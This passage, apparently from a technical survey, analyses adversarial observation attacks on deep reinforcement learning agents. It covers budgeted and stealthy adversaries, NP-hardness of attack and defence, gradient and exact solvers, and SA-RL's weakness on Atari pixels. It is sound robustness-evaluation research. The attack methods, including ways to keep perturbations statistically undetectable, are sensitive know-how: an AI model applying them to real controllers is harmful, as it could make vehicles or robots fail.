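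The theory so far gives the adversary a fresh budget at every step. An attacker worried about being noticed might instead allow itself only $N$ attacked steps per episode. What it should do now then depends on how many attacks it has left, so that number has to join the state. Write $W_n(s)$ for the victim's worst-case return when $n$ attacks remain. The adversary either waits or attacks:

$$W_n(s)=\min\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\textstyle\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)W_n(s')\big],\;\;\min_{\tilde s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\textstyle\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)W_{n-1}(s')\big]\Big\}$$

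With no attacks left, $W_0=V^{\pi}$. The number of states grows by a factor of $N+1$, which is cheap.

In the three-cell grid, one attack lowers the return of a victim starting in Y to −0.19, two lower it to −1.15 and three to −1.93. If the victim starts in X and the adversary has one attack, using it immediately gives the victim a return of 0.81, while waiting until the victim reaches Y gives −0.17. The adversary does better by waiting, but MinQ has no way to choose when to attack.

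Counting steps is easy because the count is a small whole number, but limiting the total size of all the perturbations in an episode can be much harder. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies agents that must never exceed a budget, such as a vehicle that must not run out of fuel. The paper does not discuss attacks, but an adversary with a limited total of perturbation is such an agent. It shows that a rule that ignores the running total can be arbitrarily bad, because it must either hold back all the time or risk exceeding the budget. Adding the total to the state restores optimality, and the computation stays efficient as long as the amounts added at each step are coarse enough that few different totals can occur.

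Finding the optimal adversary is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. If the victim earns $v_i$ at step $i$ of an episode unless the adversary shifts the observation by at least $w_i$, then choosing which steps to attack with a total budget of $B$ is the same as choosing which items, with values $v_i$ and weights $w_i$, to pack under a weight limit of $B$.

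The problem becomes tractable again if the adversary may slightly exceed its budget. McMahan and Zhu give a polynomial-time method for finding an adversary that does at least as well as the true optimum and exceeds the budget by at most a small chosen margin, provided that no single cost is too large. An evaluator could use the victim's return under this adversary as a lower bound on its worst-case return for the stated budget.

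*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses the limited-steps problem in environments too large for exact planning. Its critical point attack first trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step of the episode, it lists every sequence of $N$ actions it could induce, predicts where each would leave the victim a few steps later, and compares that with the predicted result of not attacking. If the predicted damage exceeds a threshold, it carries out the sequence. Otherwise, it repeats the calculation at the next step.

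In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the critical point attack made the car crash or lose control by attacking a single step. It tried 200 steering angles and looked three steps ahead. An earlier method, which attacks whenever the victim strongly prefers one action to another, needed about 80 of the episode's 400 steps for the same effect. It tended to attack on straight stretches of road, where the victim's preference was strong but a mistake did little harm. In Pong and Breakout, the critical point attack needed two steps, while the earlier method needed six in Pong and five in Breakout.

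Despite these savings, the attack does not solve the equation for $W_n$ exactly. It measures damage by a hand-made indicator, such as the car's distance from the middle of the road, because predictions of reward became inaccurate over several steps. It also uses a fixed threshold instead of comparing the value of attacking now with the value of waiting. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so 200 steering angles give 200 sequences for one step and 8 million for three. Finally, the method assumes that some perturbation can induce any given action, with no fixed cap on the perturbation's size.

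The same paper's antagonist attack trains a second agent to decide when to attack and which action to induce, so it needs no hand-made indicator. It made victims fail within three steps in the two Atari games and within five in four robot tasks. The training procedure counts the attacks used, but the agent observes only the current state, so it cannot become more selective as its attacks run out, as an optimal adversary would.

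### When each perturbation depends on the last

A sensor error that points left at one moment seldom points right a fraction of a second later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore limit how fast the perturbation may change. If $p_t=\tilde s_t-s_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the adversary must satisfy

$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon.$$

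Two perturbations within the ordinary budget differ by at most $2\epsilon$, so the second limit has no effect when $\bar\epsilon \ge 2\epsilon$. The paper's experiments usually use $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$, so an adversary that has pushed a reading as far up as possible needs ten steps to push it as far down as possible.

The adversary's current perturbation restricts which perturbations it can use next, so the argument that a separate choice in each state is optimal no longer holds. It holds again if the previous perturbation $p$ is added to the state $s$, and the same Bellman equation then applies to pairs $(s,p)$. However, this makes the problem much larger. For a robot such as Ant, the adversary has to keep track of 222 numbers instead of 111.

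The extra limit cannot make the optimal attack stronger. Every perturbation sequence that obeys both limits also obeys the first alone, so the victim's exact worst-case return can only rise or stay the same. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra limit can make an attack stronger by narrowing the search, which can be true of the attacks people find in practice. If a coupled attack beats an uncoupled one on the same victim, the uncoupled search did not find the optimal attack.

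### Victims with memory, and adversaries that cannot see the state

A false observation can keep doing harm in later steps if the victim remembers it. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* handles this in its appendix by adding the contents of the victim's memory to the adversary's state. The attack is still a Markov decision process, and its size is polynomial in the size of the victim's policy written as a table from remembered histories to action probabilities.

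That table can be enormous. A victim that remembers its last four positions on a 100-cell board has 100 million possible histories. A recurrent network, which carries a vector of real numbers from step to step, has no finite table.

A victim without a recurrent network can still have memory in this sense. A Pong agent that takes the last four images as input is memoryless if the adversary can alter all four afresh at every step. If the adversary can alter only the newest image, each altered image stays in the input for three more steps, so the adversary has to account for its earlier alterations when it plans.

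The adversary has also had a perfect view of the true state until now. If it sees only the same partial observations as the victim, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process. Its best choice can then depend on everything it has seen so far. It can summarise that history in a belief $b(s)$, the probability of each state given the evidence, which it updates after the victim takes action $a$ and a new true observation $o'$ arrives:

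$$b'(s')\;\propto\;\Pr(o'\mid s')\sum_s b(s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The Bellman equation now ranges over beliefs, and there are infinitely many of those even with only two states, so exact solutions are much harder to find. Zhang and colleagues note that the best solvers for partially observable problems handle only environments far smaller than those in modern deep reinforcement learning.

Evaluators can often avoid this difficulty by giving the adversary the true state, which is available in a simulator. Extra information never makes an optimal adversary weaker, so the agent's return against this adversary is a lower bound on its return against any attacker who sees less. The bound may be too pessimistic if real attackers would see very little.

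### When the attack must go unnoticed

Small perturbations are not necessarily hard to detect. A victim might notice that the ball in Pong no longer moves in a straight line, even if no single image looks odd. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit this kind of evidence directly. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over everything the victim sees and does in an episode without an attack, and $\rho_h$ the distribution under adversary $h$. They require

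$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_h)\le\delta,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\delta$ is the detectability limit. (The paper writes $\epsilon$ for this limit.) At $\delta=0$ the two distributions are identical, and no statistical test on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

Their one-step example shows how this changes the optimal adversary. The environment starts in a first state with probability 1/3 and in a second with probability 2/3, and the right action depends on the state. Without an attack, the victim's expected return is 1. The ordinary optimal adversary always reports the wrong state and reduces the return to 0. But the victim then sees the first state two thirds of the time instead of one third, so it could detect the attack over many episodes.

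An undetectable adversary lies every time in the first state and half the time in the second. The victim then sees the first state with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac13$, the same as it would without an adversary. The victim's return is 1/6, so avoiding detection makes the attack weaker. The adversary also has to randomise, because a deterministic rule can only tell the truth, always swap the two states or always report the same one, and only telling the truth would go undetected.

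Unlike in the basic theory, a deterministic adversary is not enough here, and the adversary cannot choose its action in each state separately, because its choice in one state depends on how often it lies in the other. In longer episodes, Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim tests its whole history for signs of an attack, so the adversary's state has to include that history. The history grows with every step, and they learn their attacks by training instead of computing them exactly.

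The problem has a more tractable version for attacks on actions. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) finds that maximising damage under a limit on an information-theoretic measure of detectability is hard in general. Replacing the measure with an upper bound on it gives a problem that can be solved, and the optimal attack for that problem follows one fixed, randomised rule. This attack respects the original limit but may be weaker than the true optimum. The paper leaves extending the method to attacks on observations for future work.

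### Why defence is harder than attack

All of these calculations assume a fixed victim. Finding the victim that does best against its own optimal adversary is a different problem, and it is much harder when the adversary attacks observations.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three states arranged in a ring. In each state, the victim can stay or move to the next. It receives a reward of 1 for moving from the first state and for staying in the second or third. (The paper's list of transitions contains small errors, but its rewards and values fit this description.) The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show the victim any of the three states at any time.

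Without an attack, a victim that plays perfectly has a value of 100 in every state. Under attack its value is 0, because the adversary can always show it a state where the best move is the wrong one for the state it is really in. A victim that chooses its moves by tossing a coin has a value of 50 in every state, with or without an adversary, because it ignores what it sees. A victim that always stays has a value of 100 from the second and third states but 0 from the first.

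No memoryless victim is best from every state. To guarantee 100 from the second and third states, a victim must stay no matter what it observes, and then it earns nothing when it starts in the first. The adversary's problem, by contrast, has a single solution that is optimal from every state.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* proves that finding the victim's best policy is NP-hard when the attacker can change observations. This holds even for an approximately best policy, and even if both sides must use memoryless policies. The proof needs only an adversary with exactly one permitted false observation in each state, where several states may share the same one. The victim must then act well without knowing exactly which state it is in. This is an ordinary partially observable problem, and such problems are already known to be NP-hard. The adversary's problem in this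 example is trivial because the adversary has no choices to make.

Memory can greatly help the victim. Zhang and colleagues held the adversary in their gridworld fixed and ran a solver for partially observable problems. The solver produced a controller for the victim with eight memory states, which almost eliminated the effect of the attack. But the controller was computed against that one adversary. A new adversary could plan against it, and evaluating the new victim would require solving the adversary's decision process again.

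If the attacker cannot alter observations, the defence problem can be solved in polynomial time in a fully observable environment with a finite number of steps. The victim knows the true state, and the attacker sees the victim's action before responding. A planner can therefore start from the last step, work out the attacker's best reply to each possible action, choose the action that leaves the victim best off, and repeat this for the step before. On the 10-by-10 board, the paper's defence algorithm finds a route that passes between the two unmonitored regions, and the victim still scores 3.

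## Why is even one perturbation hard to optimise?

The Bellman equation takes a minimum over every observation within the budget. On a small grid, a computer can try them all. When the victim is a neural network, finding that minimum is hard even for a single step. In the simplest version of the problem, the attacker is given an observation $s$, a budget $\epsilon$ and a target action $\hat a$, and must find an observation within the budget that makes the victim choose $\hat a$, or show that none exists.

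Write $z_a(\tilde s)$ for the score that the network gives action $a$, and suppose the victim takes the action with the highest score. The attack succeeds if the margin

$$g(\tilde s)=z_{\hat a}(\tilde s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}z_a(\tilde s)$$

is positive, so the attacker tries to make $g$ as large as possible. An adversary that plans well but solves this problem badly will wrongly treat some actions as out of reach.

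### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of $g$ at the true observation and moves every input by the full budget in whichever direction increases $g$:

$$\tilde s=s+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla g(s)\big)$$

If $g$ were linear, this would be the exact answer. The maximum of a linear function over a box lies at a corner, and the signs of the gradient determine which one.

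Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient before each one. If a step carries an input outside its allowed range, PGD moves it back to the nearest end of the range:

$$\tilde s^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{clip}_{[s-\epsilon,\,s+\epsilon]}\Big(\tilde s^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla g(\tilde s^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

Both methods can fail on very small networks. Most networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU with a negative input is off, and it contributes nothing to the gradient. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs, a true observation of $(0,0)$ and a budget of 1. Suppose the margin for the target action is

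$$g(x_1,x_2)=-3+x_1+x_2-4\max(0,\,x_2-\tfrac12)+6\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2-1).$$

At $(0,0)$ both ReLUs are off, the margin is −3 and the gradient is $(1,1)$, so FGSM steps to $(1,1)$. But the first ReLU turns on when $x_2$ passes ½ and brings the margin back down to −3 at $(1,1)$, so the step doesn't improve the attack.

PGD with steps of ¼ does better:

| Step | Observation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −3 |
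| 1 | (¼, ¼) | −2.5 |
| 2 | (½, ½) | −2 |
| 3 | (¾, ¾) | −2.5 |
| 4 | (1, ½) | −1.5 |
| 5 | (1, ¾) | −2.25 |

After that it alternates between the last two points. The point $(1,½)$ is a local optimum, because every small move within the budget lowers the margin. The margin there is still negative, but the observation $(-1,-1)$ has a margin of +1, so an attacker who stops at $(1,½)$ might wrongly conclude that the target action is out of reach. The better observation lies in the opposite direction, where the second ReLU turns on, and that unit contributes nothing to the gradient at $(0,0)$.

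The usual remedy is to run PGD again from random starting points. Here a run succeeds if its starting point satisfies $x_1+x_2<-1$, a region that covers one eighth of the box. Twenty random starts would all miss it about 7% of the time. With more inputs, the chance of success can be much smaller. If the second ReLU cut off a corner in the same way in a box with ten inputs, that corner would fill about one 3.7-billionth of the box.

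### Trying every case

For a network this small, there is an exact method. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly find the best observation by linear programming. Two ReLUs give four cases:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1.5, at (1, ½) |
| On | Off | −1.5, at (1, ½) |
| Off | On | +1, at (−1, −1) |
| On | On | Impossible within the budget |

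The largest of these, +1, is the true maximum. If every entry had been negative, the table would have proved that no attack exists.

Each further ReLU can double the number of cases, so $n$ ReLUs give up to $2^n$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has only 300 ReLUs, which allow up to about $2\times10^{90}$ cases. The standard network for Atari agents has more than 20,000 ReLUs.

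The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of the cases by postponing the choice of whether each ReLU is on or off. It searches for a solution to the linear constraints, repairs any ReLU whose output doesn't match its input, and splits the problem in two only when repairs aren't enough. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of the aircraft networks, at a time when other dedicated tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. But the number of cases can still grow exponentially in the worst case, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

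This difficulty is probably unavoidable, because the problem is NP-complete. A proposed attack is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the standard problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause has three parts, such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$".

A 3-SAT formula can be translated into an attack on a network with one input $x_i$ per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The true observation is ½ everywhere and the budget is ½, so the adversary can set each input to any value from 0 to 1. For the clause above, the network has the unit $\max(0,\,1-p-q-(1-r))$, which is zero if at least one part is true. Each variable also adds $\max(0,x_i)-\max(0,2x_i-1)$, which penalises values between 0 and 1 because it is zero only at 0 and 1. The target action's margin is $\tfrac14-F$, where $F$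 is the sum of all these terms.

An assignment that satisfies every clause makes $F$ zero, so the attack succeeds. Conversely, if the attack succeeds, every term is below ¼, so every input lies within ¼ of 0 or 1. Rounding the inputs then satisfies every clause, because if all three parts of some clause rounded to false, they would add up to less than ¾ and that clause's unit would exceed ¼. A fast method for finding perturbations in all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT, for which no fast method is known.

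The original proof by Katz and colleagues had two gaps. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) fixed its treatment of real-valued inputs and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with just one layer. The other gap was in the easy half of the proof, which shows that a solution can be checked quickly. This requires the solution to be reasonably short to write down, but a real number can have endless digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied the missing limit on the solution's length and extended this half of the result to all piecewise linear units.

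### What exact solvers can handle

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the problem is often much easier for trained networks. Modern verifiers first compute an upper bound on the margin over the whole box. If the bound is negative, no attack exists. If not, they split a ReLU into its on and off cases, compute a tighter bound for each, and discard any case whose bound is negative. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds an attack or proves that none exists. Similar bounds can help certify an agent's return.

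*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner among these tools, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. Some of the original proofs for the 2017 aircraft networks took days or never finished, but three tools solved all 186 problems on these networks with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

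Larger networks give mixed results. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of these allowed changes to only one pixel. For two classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it solved 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each. The benchmark's organisers had already excluded problems that a simple method could prove. On six networks trained to make such proofs possible, α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and on one of these networks it failed to finish 14% of the problems.

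The competition included no Atari agents, but their networks are no larger than many of those it did include, so a verifier could probably settle a good share of single steps. However, an adversary has to solve the problem many times. At 100 seconds per frame, the verifier would need almost 16 years to process the 5 million frames that Sun and colleagues used to train each adversary. Attackers therefore use gradient methods during training and accept that some searches will fail.

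### When the gradient is useless

Gradient search can fail against a network that isn't robust, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a designer multiplies all of a victim's scores by 1,000. The victim chooses the same actions as before and is just as easy to fool. But if its best action used to lead by 0.2, the lead is now 200, and softmax gives every other action a probability below $10^{-86}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient of the best action's probability also becomes zero, so a MinBest attack returns the original observation unchanged.

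This case is easy to fix, since the attacker can follow the gradient of the raw scores instead, but others are harder. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of traffic-sign classifiers with units that output only −1 or 1. Most small changes to a unit's input don't change its output, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. α,β-CROWN found successful attacks on 36 of the 45 problems, Vibecheck on 22, and the third-placed tool on only one. No tool proved that an attack was impossible on any of the remaining problems.

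Another benchmark is designed so that PGD misses the attacks. A deliberately simple tool, which runs PGD and then tries to prove robustness from bounds, found none of them, so an evaluator who relied on PGD alone would have found nothing wrong with these networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 attacks but gave one wrong answer, and Vibecheck found 39 with no errors.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* that researchers used more advanced attacks to break 13 recently published defences for image classifiers.

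### How much the solver matters for agents

In Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, an "actor" has to solve the one-step problem at every time step. Against ordinary Atari agents, they used FGSM to solve it, which was enough in the Pong experiment described earlier. One likely reason is the tiny budget in that experiment. Very few ReLUs switch within such a small box, so the network is almost linear there and a single gradient step is close to exact.

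Against agents trained to resist attacks, the paper gave every method 30 steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget. An input can therefore move a total of three times the budget, enough to cross its whole allowed range and turn back. The paper explains that it can be difficult to change a robust agent's decision in a game with only a few possible actions. The budgets were also larger, at 1/255 and 3/255. The second is almost 60 times the budget in the Pong experiment, so many more ReLUs can switch.

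Some attacks were weak even with 30 steps. In RoadRunner, an agent trained by Oikarinen and colleagues scored about 39,000 without interference. With a budget of 3/255, random noise cut this to 23,766, but MinQ left it at 39,866 and a version of MinBest with momentum left it at 35,598. PA-AD, also with 30 steps, cut it to 1,366. MinQ and MinBest clearly missed more damaging perturbations. They may have had the wrong objective, or their searches may have got stuck, and the scores alone don't show which.

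In other cases, almost no states have a perturbation that changes the agent's action. One robust agent in the game BankHeist provably keeps the same action in over 98% of states under any perturbation within a budget of 1/255. None of the attacks noticeably lowered its score, and a better solver could have helped only in the remaining states.

The objective the attacker gives the solver also matters. In the robust-agent experiments, the PA-AD actor minimised cross-entropy, which means making the target action as probable as possible. Suppose one false observation gives the target a probability of 40% and another action 45%, while a second gives the target 36% and two others 32% each. The first has lower cross-entropy, but only the second makes the victim choose the target.

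### A Pong agent and an image classifier

Sun and colleagues also tested whether agents are easier to fool than image classifiers. They compared a trained DQN agent for Pong with a similar network that classifies CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. For each input, they picked a random wrong action or label and ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.005, slightly more than one brightness level. The attack succeeded every time on the Pong agent and 15% of the time on the classifier.

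Their main explanation is the training objective. Training a classifier pushes the correct label's score well above the others, whereas training a DQN agent only makes its value estimates accurate, and in many situations the true values of two actions are nearly equal. For example, when the ball in Pong is far away, moving up now and moving down now may lead to the same result. If the best action leads by $m$, and the difference between two scores changes by at most $L$ per unit of perturbation, no perturbation smaller than $m/L$ can change the choice. A small lead therefore leaves little protection if $L$ is about the same for both networks, which they assume but do not measure.

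They also suggest that agents are vulnerable because their networks are small, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, while some image classifiers have a hundred layers. This may be true of agents in general, but it can't explain the gap in this experiment, because the two networks were similar.

The number of inputs may explain part of the gap. A Pong observation has about nine times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image, so small aligned changes can add up to more. The comparison also covers only one game and one classifier. The 15% is only a lower bound, because PGD may have missed perturbations that would have fooled the classifier, while the 100% is conclusive because every attack worked.

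Some of the successful attacks on the Pong agent would also have made no difference to the game, because the six actions produce only three different movements.

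## Why is learning the adversary so costly when observations are large or made of pixels?

SA-RL learns the adversary end to end, so it doesn't need a separate search for each perturbation. A single neural network takes in the true observation and outputs the change to make to it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the network to lower the victim's return. This works well on simulated robots whose observations have between 11 and 111 numbers, but on Atari games it has usually done little better than random noise.

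### How SA-RL works

SA-RL looks for a solution to the adversary's decision process by trial and error. During training, it repeats these steps:

1. The adversary's network reads the true observation $s$ and outputs a probability distribution over perturbations. The algorithm draws one perturbation $\Delta$ at random.
2. It adds $\Delta$ to $s$ and clips the result to the budget, which gives the false observation $\tilde s$.
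3. The victim sees $\tilde s$ and chooses an action.
4. The environment carries out the action in the true state and returns a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
5. The algorithm stores $s$, $\Delta$, the adversary's reward $-r$ and $s'$.

Suppose one of a robot's sensors reads 0.40, the budget is 0.075 and the network proposes a change of +0.20. After clipping, the victim sees 0.475.

After a batch of such steps, a standard algorithm such as PPO updates the adversary's network, whose parameters are $\phi$, by following an estimate of the policy gradient:

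$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\phi\log\nu_\phi(\Delta_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the adversary's expected return, $\nu_\phi(\Delta_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of the perturbation it drew at step $t$, and the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the adversary did afterwards than expected. The update makes a perturbation more likely if the victim then did worse than usual. PPO also limits how much one update can change the probabilities.

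SA-RL never uses the victim's gradients. The attacker only has to run the victim many times and record the true observations and rewards.

### Results on simulated robots

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on ordinary PPO agents for four robots. Each score is an average over 50 episodes:

| Robot | Numbers observed | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
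| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |

SA-RL was the strongest attack on all four robots. It won by a wide margin on HalfCheetah and Ant, the two it made run backwards. The Walker2d result is less certain because the gap of 250 points is only about twice its standard error. The comparison also favors SA-RL, since its score is the lowest from 100 to 200 trained adversaries, while Robust Sarsa's is the lowest from 30.

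SA-RL is still a useful attack on observations of this size. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained agents for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with six methods meant to make them robust, then attacked them with SA-RL, Robust Sarsa and PA-AD. SA-RL was the strongest of the three attacks in 7 of the 18 combinations of robot and training method.

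### How large is the search?

Suppose the adversary must raise or lower each number in an observation by exactly $\epsilon$, as the best attack on a linear network does. Hopper's 11 numbers allow $2^{11}=2{,}048$ perturbations, which a computer could try one by one. Ant's 111 numbers allow about $2.6\times10^{33}$, and the 28,224 numbers in a single Atari input allow $2^{28{,}224}$, or about $10^{8496}$.

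These counts exaggerate the difficulty, because a learner that follows a gradient doesn't try the candidates one by one. If the victim's network is close to linear within the budget, each pixel can be set separately, which takes 28,224 decisions instead of a search through $10^{8496}$ combinations. FGSM makes all these decisions with one gradient calculation. Many candidates also have the same effect, since a Pong agent has only six actions. SA-RL found a highly damaging attack in Ant, even though the search space there is about $10^{30}$ times larger than in Hopper.

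### Noisy gradients

SA-RL has to estimate its gradient from random trials, and the estimate gets worse as the number of outputs grows. In *SEBA*, a paper on attacking agents that see images, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) attribute SA-RL's weakness on pixels to inefficient exploration and weak, noisy gradients.

A simplified case shows how the noise grows. Suppose the adversary always faces the same observation, which has $n$ numbers, and the effect on its return is linear, with gradient $g$. In each trial, the learner adds random noise to its current perturbation, with $\xi$ for the noise in units of its standard deviation. It then multiplies $\xi$ by the resulting change in return, which is proportional to $g\cdot\xi$. After rescaling, the estimate from one trial is

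$$\hat g=\xi\,(g\cdot\xi).$$

This is correct on average, but any one trial changes all $n$ numbers at once and gives a single result, so the learner can't tell which changes helped. If the entries of $\xi$ are independent standard normal variables, the expected squared error after $N$ trials is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2=\frac{n+1}{N}\,\|g\|^2.$$

The error is as large as the gradient until the number of trials, $N$, reaches $n+1$, where $n$ is the number of outputs. This takes 12 trials for Hopper, 112 for Ant and 28,225 for an Atari input. The number of trials needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of outputs, not exponentially as the number of candidates would suggest.

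The table shows the typical angle between the estimated and true gradients after 2,000 trials. At 90°, the estimate would contain no information about the true gradient's direction. The table also compares random noise of $\pm\epsilon$ with the best possible shift. For a linear network with equal-sized weights, the noise typically changes the output $1/\sqrt n$ times as much as the best shift does.

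| Observation | Numbers | Extreme perturbations | Angle after 2,000 trials | Random noise as a share of the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 2,048 | 4° | 30% |
| Ant | 111 | $2.6\times10^{33}$ | 13° | 9% |
| Atari | 28,224 | $10^{8496}$ | 75° | 0.6% |

Real training is harder in that the adversary perturbs every step of an episode, so the effect of one perturbation is mixed up with those of the others and with chance events in the game. However, a neural network can apply what it learns about one frame to similar frames, which makes learning easier.

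### Perturbations that change nothing

The calculation above assumed that every perturbation affects the return at least slightly. This is roughly true for a robot with continuous actions, because a small change in its observation usually changes the forces at its joints a little. The assumption fails for a DQN agent, because it picks the same action unless the perturbation changes which one has the highest estimated value.

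Suppose the best possible perturbation could shift the difference between two actions' values by 3, and the preferred action leads by 1. With 11 inputs of equal weight, randomly shifting each input by $\pm\epsilon$ changes the action about one time in nine. With 28,224 inputs, the chance is below $10^{-690}$. An adversary exploring with such noise would almost certainly never see a success, so its estimated gradient would be pure noise. Random noise does change the action in frames where two actions are nearly tied, but the choice between them often hardly matters.

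Experiments with random noise fit this explanation. Noise cut agents' returns by about a third in Hopper and Walker2d, so an untrained adversary there already does some damage and can learn from it. In Ant, returns fell by only 7%. In Sun and colleagues' Atari experiments, noise did not change the DQN agents' average scores in Pong and Freeway over 1,000 games. They note that SA-RL behaves much like random noise at the start of training, so it has almost nothing to learn from in these games.

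Sparse feedback can make SA-RL fail even when the observation is tiny. In MountainCar, the agent observes only two numbers and has to rock a car with a weak engine back and forth to climb a hill. It loses a point for every step until the car gets there, up to a limit of 200 steps. Sun and colleagues found that SA-RL lowered a DQN agent's return to −128, while PA-AD, with the same amount of training, lowered it to within a point of the minimum of −200. They attribute SA-RL's failure to the sparse rewards. The adversary gains a point at every step whatever it does, and learns something useful only when it delays the car's arrival. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and observes four numbers, SA-RL eventually matched PA-AD but took longer.

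### Larger networks and the price of experience

An adversary that outputs an image may need a much larger network. Sun and colleagues say their adversary uses the same network as their A2C agent, which has 512 units in its last hidden layer. If each of those units connects to all 28,224 outputs, the output layer alone has about 14.5 million weights. An output layer that chooses among six actions has only about 3,000, and the rest of the network has about 1.7 million. An image generator that applies the same small filters across the whole screen can avoid most of this growth.

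Network size matters less for robots, where training time depends mainly on the number of steps. In Sun and colleagues' timings on a single graphics card, SA-RL took 1.92 hours for 2 million steps on Walker2d and 4.88 hours for 5 million on Ant. Both took about an hour per million steps, although Ant's observation is more than six times as long.

Each trial requires the victim to choose an action and the simulator to carry it out. PPO and similar algorithms also discard most of their data after each update, because data from an old version of the adversary is less useful for improving the new one. An attacker with the victim's gradients can find which pixels affect the victim without these trials, using one calculation on a saved frame.

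An attacker who can test only the real system may be unable to collect millions of steps. Evaluators with a simulator can, but they have to do it again for every adversary they train. Andam and colleagues estimate that testing their six training methods against large sets of learned attackers took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, even though no robot's observation contained more than 17 numbers.

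### Results on Atari games

Sun and colleagues ran SA-RL against seven DQN agents and six A2C agents that play Atari games. They trained the adversaries with ACKTR, another policy-gradient algorithm, for 5 million frames against each DQN agent and 10 million against each A2C agent. The scores below are averages over 1,000 games against DQN agents. The MinBest column shows how much harm was possible within the same budget.

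| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | MinBest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | 20 | −10 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 53 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 | 17,012 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 12 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 202 | 30 |

SA-RL's best result relative to random noise was in Tutankham, where it did only 9% better. The longer training against A2C agents didn't help. In Breakout, for example, the victim scored 353 under SA-RL, 355 under noise and 86 under MinBest. In a few games the victim scored slightly higher under SA-RL than under noise.

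SA-RL did somewhat better with larger budgets. An A2C agent for BankHeist scored 1,228 without an attack. With a budget of 1/255, its score fell to 1,132 under SA-RL and 1,223 under random noise. With a budget of 3/255, it fell to 928 under SA-RL and 1,064 under noise. The SA-RL adversary had clearly learned something, but MinBest was still much stronger, reducing the score to 972 with the smaller budget and 697 with the larger one.

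### Is SA-RL inefficient on pixels, or does it fail altogether?

Sun and colleagues call SA-RL "computationally intractable" when observations are images, but their experiments support a weaker conclusion. They gave SA-RL as many training steps as PA-AD, which is a fair test of efficiency but doesn't show how SA-RL would perform with a hundred times more. PA-AD is also their own method, so they had less reason to improve SA-RL. Zhang and colleagues, who invented SA-RL, tested it only on the four robots, so they have no Atari result to compare with.

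The tiny budgets probably made SA-RL look worse, because smaller random perturbations are less likely to change an action. But the budgets were large enough for a strong attack, as MinBest's scores show.

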